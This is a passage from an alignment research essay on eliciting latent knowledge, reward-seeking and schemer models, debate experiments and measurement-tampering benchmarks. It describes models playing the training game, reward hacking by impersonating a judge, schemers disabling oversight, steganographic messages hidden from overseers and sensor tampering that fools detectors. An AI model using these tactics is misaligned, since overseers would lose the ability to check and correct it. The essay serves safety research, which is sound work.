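Some expect the intended behaviour to come naturally. Christiano's impression in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* was that a large fraction of optimists expected developers to find some strategy that gets smart enough models to report their beliefs honestly. One reason for this hope is that a capable model must already understand what is going on, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer a question. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, offers some encouragement by judging most current language models to be "pretty well aligned". But a feedback-modelling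 policy would also look well aligned wherever people can check its behaviour, so this judgement doesn't show which of the two policies the models learned.

Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, expects the opposite. She argues that a model that understands how people train it can get more reward by "playing the training game" than by being honest, because people's ratings contain systematic errors. She thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to train the most powerful models they can, make only naive efforts at safety, and find that training on human feedback across diverse tasks keeps working until models can do frontier research on their own. In the *Appendices*, she writes that she would expect a takeover eventually even if developers tested for unintended behaviour and changed the training to eliminate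 it. She doesn't consider it inevitable, since people might become worried enough to switch to a different strategy.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) explains why the behaviour is difficult to remove. A policy that knows enough about its own training can behave as intended most of the time and exploit a flaw only where it predicts that its supervisors won't notice. When the supervisors catch and penalise misbehaviour, the policy learns which kinds they notice. They then can't easily tell whether it has improved or is misbehaving more subtly.

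Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, challenges the assumption that training on reward makes a system want reward. The equation for one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods helps to show why. After a policy π takes action a in state s and receives reward R, the method changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a | s),

where α is a small constant and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces the action. The policy doesn't have to observe R or represent it. The game-playing agent that learned to run right received its reward for reaching a coin, and what it acquired was a habit of running right. Turner concludes that reward shapes a policy without thereby becoming its goal. His point doesn't apply to the agent in the box-and-camera argument, because Cohen and colleagues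 assume from the start an agent that predicts its reward and plans to maximise it.

The equation doesn't rule out reward-seeking either. If a policy sometimes considers what its grader will accept, and doing so earns more reward than its other habits, the same update strengthens that tendency. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* gives a simple version of the argument, that reinforcement learning tends to create models that systematically score well on their reward function. A model can score well without representing reward, so whether training produces reward-seeking depends on whether the model thinks about the grader during training and how often this increases its reward.

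Hopper's small network could hardly have produced them. A language model, however, has been trained on text about graders, rewards and its own kind of training before reinforcement learning begins. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents which only discuss reward hacking can make a model do it more or less often.

Vivek Hebbar's *How training-gamers might function (and win)* (2025) argues that a reward-seeking model would be only slightly slower than one that simply has good habits, because it need not reason about its grader before every step. It can rely on habits for routine work and override them when it expects them to reduce its reward, much as a chess player plays familiar openings from memory but stops to think when the opponent does something odd. In sufficiently varied training environments, Hebbar expects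 such a model to outperform one that values its habits for their own sake.

Joe Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two reasons a model might pursue reward. A *terminal* training-gamer wants the reward itself, while an *instrumental* one wants it to serve a later aim. The instrumental kind is the deceptively aligned model described earlier, which Carlsmith and others also call a *schemer*.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) put these possibilities into what they call the behavioral selection model. They look for the patterns of thought whose actions during training do most to get those same patterns selected. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists three prominent answers:

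- *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something close to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want to be selected because it gives them power to use for some other purpose.
- *Kludges* want a collection of things that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the specific tests.

Kludges come closest to what Turner describes. If only one way of behaving gets the most reward, ideal kludges, reward-seekers and schemers all behave identically in training, and all hack the reward when they can. After training, a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward whenever circumstances allowed, and a schemer would try to disable oversight once it could get away with it. A kludge is unlikely to pursue a strategy very different from anything it did in training.

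*Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that reward on the current episode is only one thing a fitness-seeker might want, and that nearby motives are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. According to the follow-up, the behavioral selection model also ignores how a model's own reflection affects its motives, which might turn out to be the dominant influence. Motives may also change after training, as models communicate with one another and remember more, just as culture has changed what people want.

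Each position can be tested against observations that would count against it.

| Position | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answering generalises naturally | More capable models answer truthfully even where nobody can check | A model's internal calculations track a fact that the model denies, mainly where raters would be fooled |
| Cotra | Capable models exploit raters' errors, and do so more subtly after penalties | Models that know about a blind spot, and know that using it would raise their reward, leave it alone throughout long training |
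| Turner | Models act on learned habits and drives, not on predictions of reward | Changing only what a model believes about its grader changes its behaviour on many unrelated tasks |
| Hebbar | Models drop a habit once they learn that it no longer earns reward | The habit persists in a capable model that knows this, until further training removes it |
| Carlsmith's instrumental training-gamer | The model seeks reward only while this serves a later aim | It goes on seeking reward after this has stopped serving any later aim |
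| Mallen and Shlegeris | Long training removes motives that consistently cost reward | Such a motive survives long training with its influence undiminished |

The evidence so far bears most directly on Turner's row. Højmark and colleagues changed what training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 believed about the grader, and found that later checkpoints acted more in line with what they believed the grader rewarded. This result is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that trained models never act on beliefs about reward, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that training on reward doesn't automatically make reward the goal, since the effect grew during one particular training run.

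The same observation is much less useful for telling whether a model wants reward for its own sake (terminal) or as a means to something later (instrumental). *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gives its own interpretation of o3's reasoning as "we can't tell what it is", and describes a common first reaction that the model merely wanted reward on the current episode and was therefore less worrying. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* leans towards the terminal reading for current models. It also says the distinction matters to developers because the argument that reward-seeking will make a model harder to correct is strongest for the instrumental kind.

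More examples of ordinary behaviour won't resolve this. *From personas to intentions* criticises existing methods for relying on such examples and calls for evidence that can distinguish competing hypotheses about a model's motives. To distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, that evidence would have to come from situations that the model believes are real and in which seeking reward and gaining later influence require different actions.

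## Why better feedback leaves a rival in place

Developers who can't predict which policy training will find can try to collect labels that only the intended policy fits. In the SmartVault, the human simulator fits every label because a person produced the labels from the video and the list of actions. If developers could learn the truth some other way about scenes that would fool that person, they could add labels that the simulator would get wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider three increasingly ambitious ways to get such labels. Each rules out the simulator it targets, but a more sophisticated simulator still fits the labels.

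### Letting the operator label the scene

In the simplest proposal, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool a colleague watching the video. The operator supplies the label, because she knows what she did.

Suppose someone looking for weaknesses in the camera's software could think of 100. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds her plan around number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is working. The operator labels the camera as not working, so a reporter that predicts the observer's conclusion gets this scene wrong.

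Such errors could add up. If the observer picks her three ideas at random, she has a 3% chance of finding the weakness the operator used. If 500 of 10,000 scenes are of this kind (an invented number), a reporter that simulates the observer gets about 485 labels wrong. The direct translator gets a label wrong only when the operator has fooled the predictor too.

However, a reporter can stay within human concepts and search them more thoroughly than the observer did. It checks all 100 weaknesses, finds number 9 and agrees with the operator. A perfect search could take far too long, so Christiano and colleagues consider a rival that makes the best inference it can within human concepts. If the predictor correctly forecast that the video would look normal, it must have found the weakness, and they argue that the rival would then find it too. If the predictor missed the weakness, the direct translator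 is wrong as well. They acknowledge that this argument skips some subtleties, since finding something in human terms may take a different amount of computation than finding it in the predictor's terms.

The two reporters give different answers when the vault's AI uses knowledge that people lack. For example, it might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the physics. The direct translator reports the tampering, but the rival has no concept that would reveal it, so it reports that all is well. A human operator could have taken the same actions by chance, but she would have been as unaware of the tampering as the observer, so her label would have been wrong too.

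### Giving people AI assistants

Developers could respond by teaching people about transistors. AI assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, so that an operator could stage this kind of tampering and label it correctly.

The assistants might themselves mislead people. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. *Iterated amplification* repeatedly splits a hard task until the parts are small enough for a person to check directly. Christiano and colleagues see many possible problems with such methods but assume for the sake of argument that they work, and that the assistants honestly explain whatever they find.

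The new rival models the operator working with an assistant. It answers correctly about everything that people and their assistants managed to work out, and incorrectly about some of what they didn't. These errors remain possible if gradient descent can learn some things with fewer resources than an assistant needs to explain them. For example, training a model to explain why a particular protein folds as it does could plausibly take far more resources than training a more powerful version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

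The amount of computation matters here because the method is meant to add only a little to what training the system already requires. Suppose training the predictor takes 1,000 units of computation and the developers can use 100 more. If explaining a piece of knowledge takes as much computation as learning it did, the assistants can explain only a tenth of what the predictor knows.

A developer willing to pay ten times as much could reject this counterexample. The authors keep the limit on cost to remove the economic incentive to build the cheaper system that nobody understands. They also concede that the counterexample would be weakened by a good argument that people can learn anything gradient descent can learn, but they don't know of one.

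### Letting people adopt the best model

If gradient descent is better than science at finding useful models, people could use it to choose their own beliefs. This is *imitative generalisation*. A network learns to predict what a person would forecast if she changed her model of the world in a given way. The method then searches for the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes she finds improbable. In symbols, it looks for the change Z that maximises

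log p(Z) + Σ log p(xᵢ | Z),

where p(Z) is the probability the person gives to the change, and p(xᵢ | Z) is the probability she would give to observation xᵢ after accepting it.

If this works, the person learns the fact about transistors before ordinary science discovers it, and she can then label scenes that the previous rival gets wrong. But the search rewards good forecasts, and the model that forecasts best may not represent diamonds or robbers. In the invented example below, a person who changes nothing gives each observation a probability of 0.5, and the last two columns show how much each change improves the score (using natural logarithms).

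| Change to the person's model | Probability she gives the change | Probability of each observation afterwards | Gain with 100 observations | Gain with 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fact about transistors | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 11 | 175 |
| Replace the whole model with an unfamiliar one | 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.9 | 13 | 542 |

The unfamiliar model barely wins with 100 observations and wins easily with 1,000, because the penalty for its improbability applies only once. The person can then forecast the video extremely well but can't say whether the diamond is in the vault. The search might also keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to, which is worse if she doesn't notice.

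Christiano and colleagues think that the earlier example of ontology mismatch, a predictor that represents people as collections of atoms, is unlikely to arise and that science would handle it unusually well. An AI system might instead use a higher-level model than ours, forecasting society from principles about how ideas spread without representing what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about models that are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and that people lack the language to describe.

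A concept that is missing from the AI's model can still have a correct translation. Suppose people think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party and people would blame miasma, the authors want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people use the word to explain. If a poisoner instead got the guest list and targeted each guest, they want the AI to say that miasma was absent. They wouldn't treat a wrong answer about miasma as a decisive failure, though, because the concept is too vague.

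They leave open the possibility of translation. If aliens simulating our universe gave us the program, we might find ourselves in it within a few years, even if working out its rules through science would have taken tens of thousands. The right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it, but nobody has described how to recognise it for an arbitrary model. Until someone does, developers have to label some examples and train a reporter on them, which leaves them with the original problem.

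### Why the rival keeps coming back

The table sorts possible thefts by how the plan hides them. The direct translator reports all of them, provided that the predictor represents them.

| How the plan hides the theft | Who could label it correctly | Simulators that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | Anyone who watches the video | None |
| A software weakness the observer didn't think of | The operator | The simulated observer |
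| Physics that assistants can explain | An operator with assistants | The above, and the best inference within ordinary human concepts |
| Physics that only gradient descent finds in time, in a model that keeps familiar concepts | A person who has adopted that model | The above, and the simulated operator with assistants |
| A mechanism in a model without familiar concepts | Nobody, by these methods | All of the above, and the simulated person who has adopted the best model |

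Every improvement in the feedback moves the boundary down a row, but it also creates a policy that predicts the improved feedback and so fits the new labels perfectly. The proof in the second section still applies after each improvement, because it assumes that the policy can predict the labels and assumes nothing about how good they are. Better labels remove the rival only if they are right about every situation the system will meet, or if they depend on something the system can't predict.

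### What the improvements are still worth

Better feedback still helps, despite this pattern. Each row of the table enlarges the agreement set, and a system that never finds a plan from the bottom rows does no harm by misjudging such plans.

How much better feedback helps depends on how hard the system searches. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would fool the original judge, and one in a million would fool a judge with assistants. A planner that examines 1,000 plans at random has about a 10% chance of finding one that fools the original judge and a 0.1% chance of finding one that fools the assisted judge. If it examines a million, it is almost certain to find one that fools the original judge and has a 63% chance of finding one that fools the assisted judge. Better feedback therefore protects well against a planner that searches little, but the protection becomes weak when the planner far outstrips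 its judges.

According to Christiano and colleagues, some people who are optimistic about AI safety have this kind of protection in mind. They would train only weaker systems, using methods such as debate that break tasks into pieces people can understand. Those systems might then help humanity reach a more stable position, for example by solving the remaining problem. The plan works only if the weaker systems become useful before they can outwit the people who assess them.

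Better feedback may also increase the computation the rival needs. If a judge splits a question into ten parts, then splits each part the same way, for five rounds in all, she ends up with 100,000 small questions. Simulating all her answers takes far more computation than simulating one person looking at a video, while the direct translator needs no more than before. An efficient rival would use shortcuts, since it only has to predict the final verdict. But if the verdict is nearly always right, the shortcut that needs the least computation may be to work out the truth and then adjust it for the judge's few known mistakes. Developers could then try to extract the step that works out the truth.

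### Experiments with debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debating opponent makes a weak judge harder to exploit. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model replaces the human rater. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the trained model's answers were correct. The judge could solve only about 67% of the held-out problems itself.

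In the debate version, the trained model plays two roles. As Alice it writes a solution, and as Bob it argues that the solution is wrong. The judge then votes eight times. If Alice wins six of the votes, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that trained Alice on the answers directly.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did so about 90% of the time. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters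 more because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

Debate led to its own form of exploitation. In preliminary runs, Bob won almost every time by writing long critiques, until the researchers limited their length. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. In two separate tests, they used the correct answers to set Bob's reward. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for doing so, but he made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict, so his ability to work out the truth was little help when the judge couldn't tell whether to believe him.

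In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something in the training prevents it. They propose that training Bob alongside Alice could do this. Critics that didn't learn gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. When Bob learns, a policy that models the feedback has to keep up with his changes. But Alice and Bob share one network, so it can use what it learns about attacking solutions when it writes them.

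Other experiments have tested judges without training the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy didn't improve. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Even after a debate, human verdicts would make poor training labels, since more than four in ten were wrong.

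Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. With only five pairs this is a hypothesis, but it suggests that a widening gap between system and judge could increase the critic's advantage in judging answers while leaving the judge able to check fewer of its claims.

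None of these experiments distinguishes between the two policies. Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues measured how often judges are right, which indicates the size of the agreement set. Kenton and colleagues showed that a model in training exploits a judge's errors, and does so less when a critic exposes them. But Alice could have learned to impersonate the judge by trial and error, without modelling it. A debate-trained Alice who gives the right answer may be reporting what she believes or predicting what will survive Bob's attack. Telling these apart would require problems on which she has the right answer but the judge would reject it even after a debate.

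### Labels from facts the judge can't see

Developers sometimes know things that the ordinary judge has no access to. In the parcel example, they may have packed the cartons themselves. Their packing record then gives the right label for an empty carton that fools the judge, and for a carton containing a brick, which would fool a judge with a scale.

Checking a few labels against the record can still leave the wrong policy ahead if the developers train on them together with many bad labels. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 scenes contain an empty carton, and that the developers check a random 1% of all scenes against the record. About five of the empty cartons get the label "no", while the judge labels the other 495 "yes". If the developers train on all 10,000 labels, the truthful policy disagrees with 495 of them and a policy that copies the judge disagrees with only five. If they train on the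 100 checked scenes alone, the truthful policy has no errors and the copying policy has five.

Hidden facts also have to leave some trace in what the system observes. If the camera and the scale gave the same readings whatever was in the carton, the truthful policy would also have to guess, and training on the labels wouldn't favour it. Friedl and colleagues (2026) define the problem of getting honest reports about variables hidden from the person asking. They use causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions depend on what it observes.

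When these conditions hold, the labels separate the truthful policy from one that models the ordinary judge, but not from one that predicts the packing record, because the record matches the truth on every scene the developers packed. When nobody packed a parcel, there is no record, and the record-predicting policy might either tell the truth or fall back on what the judge would say. To fall back, it must distinguish packed scenes from others, so developers can make this policy harder to learn by making the packed scenes look like the rest.

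They can do this only for deceptions that somebody knows how to stage or detect. The operator's labels in the SmartVault have the same limit, so they miss the transistor trick. The answer key in the mathematics experiment covered every training problem, but Kenton and colleagues note that developers who had such a key for a task would train on it directly. When a task needs a judge because no key exists, developers have to train on hidden facts about other cases and rely on the policy to generalise. Even within mathematics, the gap between reward on training problems and reward on held-out problems was much larger for the model trained on the key than for the models trained with a judge, and the researchers don't yet know why.

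## Penalties meant to rule out the simulated judge

If two reporters give the same answers on every training scene, developers can still try to tell them apart by how they compute those answers. The simplest attempts penalise complexity and running time, but both penalties can favour the human simulator when the predictor is very large. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for features more specific to simulation. The human simulator uses the finished video, while the direct translator uses what the predictor computed about the diamond before generating that video.

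### Three penalties from 2021

The predictor computes the predicted video last, after its other variables. A reporter that needs the video before it can answer may therefore be simulating the judge. Developers could penalize the reporter for all the computation the predictor did to produce the variables the reporter reads. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the inputs, which take almost no computation to produce, and redo the predictor's work itself.

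Suppose a thief fools the camera with a fake screen and takes the diamond, and the screen rips after he has gone. Suppose also that the predictor takes 40 million steps to determine that the diamond is stolen, and 100 million in total to finish the video. The penalty counts 40 million steps for the direct translator but all 100 million for the human simulator, because the person's answer depends on whether she sees the screen rip.

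In the counterexample, the predictor sometimes works out what a person will believe before it works out what is true. A careful robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Suppose the predictor has established after 10 million steps that the camera will be rigged, so the person is certain to think the diamond is safe. A bad reporter can answer "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that the person will believe so. It needs 10 million steps here, while the translator needs 40 million. Training favours this shortcut only if it sometimes saves time on the training scenes. It would save time on a scene where the robber rigs the camera but then abandons the theft, because the label "safe" is correct there.

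Another penalty relies on a translator being specific to its predictor. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, the translator might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in a predictor that uses those variables for something else. The human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with, where "works well" means roughly that its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predictions. If the simulator works with 2³⁰⁰⁰ times as many predictors as the translator, its penalty is 3,000 bits larger, which could cancel a simplicity advantage of up to 3,000 bits.

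A simulator can avoid this penalty by memorising what its predictor looks like. It checks the predictor before answering and outputs nonsense if it finds a different one, so it works with exactly one predictor. Memorising takes parameters, so a penalty on complexity might rule this out. But a huge predictor can have a short description, as a physics simulation does when an enormous number of atoms follow the same few laws. Christiano and colleagues still saw promise in this penalty for what they considered the typical case, where the reporter is much less complex than the predictor.

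Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across scenes. Suppose tampering occurs in two scenes with nearly identical actions and footage, but is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is probably simulating a person. If developers choose the scenes at random, a cheating reporter has to be able to pass an enormous number of possible comparisons, and answering honestly might be the way to pass them all that takes the least computation.

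The alternative to an honest reporter is one that gives whatever answers will look consistent to a person. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a reporter always exists, since otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth, without any preference for simple explanations. It is less clear that it would take less effort than an honest reporter. They argue that the effort needed to look consistent depends mostly on the human's model of the world, so it need not grow with the predictor, but they call this argument "very far from watertight".

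They first thought the hard part was finding any loss function that favors the direct translator. By the end, they thought several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they no longer knew whether there was a fundamental obstacle or only a series of technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Making honest answers pay for themselves

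In 2021, Christiano also proposed a way to remove the cause of the simulator's advantage in simplicity. A system that predicts people needs a model of how they use words, and an honest policy needs rules for what the words mean, so a system that has both seems to specify the same information twice. Christiano suggested specifying the language once, in the honest policy, and then using it to narrow down the model of people.

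In his example, the system's model of the world, including the people in it, takes about a trillion bits to describe. Answering honestly takes another 10,000 bits, while predicting people's answers takes only another 1,000. A preference for short descriptions therefore selects the simulator.

Christiano would have the system learn both ways of answering, in two stages. The first stage specifies half of the world model and both ways of answering, at a cost of N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the rest of the world model, including the people, but considers only people whose answers match the honest ones on a carefully checked set of questions. If one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible models of people uses language correctly, this condition saves 10,000 bits. The total is

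(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

The condition saves as many bits as the honest policy adds, so honest answering only ties with the simulator. Christiano didn't think the method could do better. The model of people can agree with the honest policy by containing a copy of it, so the condition can't save more than the 10,000 bits needed to specify that policy.

Christiano suggested breaking the tie by adding questions on which a more careful labelling process corrects the ordinary raters' mistakes. As with the better labels in the previous section, this rules out the ordinary simulator but not a simulator of the careful process. He hoped the second simulator would take more bits to specify, and in his example it takes 2,000. A system that predicts both the careful process and the ordinary raters needs at least 2,000 bits on top of N, less whatever the agreement condition saves.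 It needs more bits than the honest system only if that saving is below 1,000 bits. Christiano thought a small saving was plausible because the two labelling processes usually agree, but he expected few of the proposal's details to survive.

### The prize of 2022

The public contest for new strategies drew 197 proposals in January and February 2022. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if it defeated all the counterexamples already published. The organisers then described new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

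Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary more, as a sign that they are sensitive to what is happening in the world. If a hacked camera makes a theft look exactly like an ordinary day, the human simulator gives the same answers in both cases, and the direct translator doesn't. But a simulator can also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness. It works out which worlds the person would consider possible given the footage, picks one at random and answers as if that world were real. Its answers then vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

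Random answers are of little use, so a more popular idea was to reward answers that help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is *steganography*, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text. If the reporter can phrase each answer in two ways, 1,000 answers can carry a hidden message of 1,000 bits. Developers could allow only "yes" and "no" and check that the answers are consistent. The reporter would then have to hide its message in its answers about facts that the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers can avoid such irrelevant questions, but wherever tampering is possible, the footage also doesn't settle some relevant facts, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

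Under the continuity proposal, developers could penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched diamond. He takes one second to raise it on his first attempt and half as long on each later one, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts, then abruptly reports that the diamond is safe. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The penalty fails if a small change in the predictor's state can represent a large change in the world. For example, if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" reverses a fact, so the direct translator's answers change sharply and it is penalised instead.

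Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state into a summary that can answer many questions but can't be used to reconstruct the footage. Without the footage, a reporter can't simulate a person watching it, but the compressor can run that simulation first and store only what the person would conclude. This summary can be shorter than a truthful one because it leaves out everything that would mean nothing to the person. The most direct way to do this is to enumerate every possible world, which is far too slow. The organisers expected a practical compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

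Causal interventions test whether the reporter's answers stay consistent with one another when the predictor's state changes. Developers look for the smallest change to that state that makes the reporter say the diamond is gone. They then rerun the later part of the predictor's calculation and ask a person whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. In the counterexample, the reporter simulates a person but also checks one fixed part of the predictor's calculation for alterations. If it finds one, it treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a person answering under that supposition. Writing the code is a very small change, so the search finds it, and the answers that follow are plausible because they come from a model of the person who judges them.

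One proposal is to train a series of increasingly capable predictors and require each reporter to differ only slightly from the last. It resembles a hope that the organisers attribute to many machine learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each later update is small. This can fail when a predictor acquires a new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, for example, it might start to track individual cells as well as moving objects. Even if the new method has little influence at first, translating it takes a complete new set of rules, and adding a human simulator for that part alone may be simpler. The reporter would then be honest about only part of the predictor's knowledge.

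All these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. Several need a further pessimistic assumption, so the proposals they defeat might still work if that assumption is false.

| Proposal | Further assumption that the counterexample needs |
|---|---|
| Reward varied answers | None |
| Penalise reporters that could easily be adapted to predict people | None, since the simulator can scramble its own workings and still be cheaper than translation |
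| Reward usefulness to another AI | None if wording is free; otherwise, that the reporter can cheaply hide messages in a consistent story |
| Require continuity | The predictor's state doesn't vary smoothly with the world |
| Compress the predictor's state | There is a cheap way to approximate the best compression without translating |
| Test causal interventions | The predictor doesn't keep each kind of fact in a fixed place |
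| Train a sequence of reporters | New ways of predicting arrive without useful intermediate steps, and the predictor gains little by translating between old and new |

Proposals that failed without a further assumption got at most an honourable mention. The organisers thought the assumption about hidden messages in consistent stories was substantial enough to justify prizes for the proposals that required it.

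### Tests with planted errors

Experimenters can build cases where they know the truth and the training signal is wrong, even though they can't yet build a predictor with alien concepts. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. Lines of code for a robber and a protector then change the list, and the program takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In one program, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has rewritten the code behind the other two measurements. All three measurements then indicate a diamond, although the vault no longer contains one.

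Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*, as opposed to a *real positive*, where the measurements look good because the diamond is safe. Each of their four datasets has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they may not. In the diamond dataset, the trusted part has 5,000 training programs and the untrusted part has 20,000, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. They trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to make it detect the truth without any true labels from the untrusted part. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

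One of their better techniques, which Christiano helped devise, uses botched attempts at tampering. If the shine indicates a diamond and the hardness doesn't, someone has probably tampered with one of the measurements. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to separate these inconsistent cases from the trusted ones. When tampering succeeds, the measurements agree, but the activations may still resemble those of a botched attempt.

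On the diamond programs, this probe and three other techniques did much better than simple baselines. A second dataset consists of stories by GPT-4 in which AI systems have to reach a profit target and some forge the bank's website instead. The probe did best there but was far from perfect. It also beat the baselines on a third dataset, about edits to texts. No technique improved on the best baseline on the fourth dataset, where the task was to tell correct programs from wrong ones that pass their tests. For example, a function meant to add two numbers might double the first instead, and pass because its tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

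The last two datasets contain no failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence, which may explain the weaker results, though Roger and colleagues weren't sure. They also planted the tampering themselves, so no system in the experiments had learned to evade the detectors. A reporter trained against a penalty might learn to.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers on cue. They fine-tuned eight language models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentions Bob. In the arithmetic set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 12 + 34 = 56 and rejects 12 + 34 = 46.

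The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is trained to give, so a probe can fit the data by tracking either the truth or what the model will say. This is a small version of the choice between the two reporters, with the model's output in place of the judge's opinion. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the output.

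The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. On the same kind of score as before, where 0.5 is guessing, it reached 0.79. A probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts reached 0.87, and one trained to predict Bob's answers reached 0.53.

Mallen and colleagues also tested *contrast-consistent search*, a method related to the consistency penalty. It finds a probe without labels, requiring only that a statement and its negation get opposite answers with some confidence. It recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers ran it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they ran it on all the questions, including Bob's. Many features of a text are consistent under negation, so the search could meet the requirement by finding a feature other than truth.

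These results show that a simple probe can find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one, but the conditions were favourable. The models had learned from human text, which expresses the right answers in human terms, and a short round of fine-tuning then added a simple error. The counterexamples, by contrast, concern predictors whose concepts have no short translation into human terms. Even in this experiment, the best method recovered less of the gap when fine-tuning adjusted all the weights (69%) than when it adjusted a small add-on to the network (76%).

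### Looking for unusual causes

After the contest, Christiano developed a less ambitious alternative to translation in a 2022 essay. This alternative, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, checks whether a model reached its output in the usual way. Roger and colleagues summarize the idea in terms of why several sensors agree. In trusted scenes, the sensors all indicate a diamond because there is one. If they agree for some other reason in a new scene, the detector can raise an alarm even if nobody can identify that reason.

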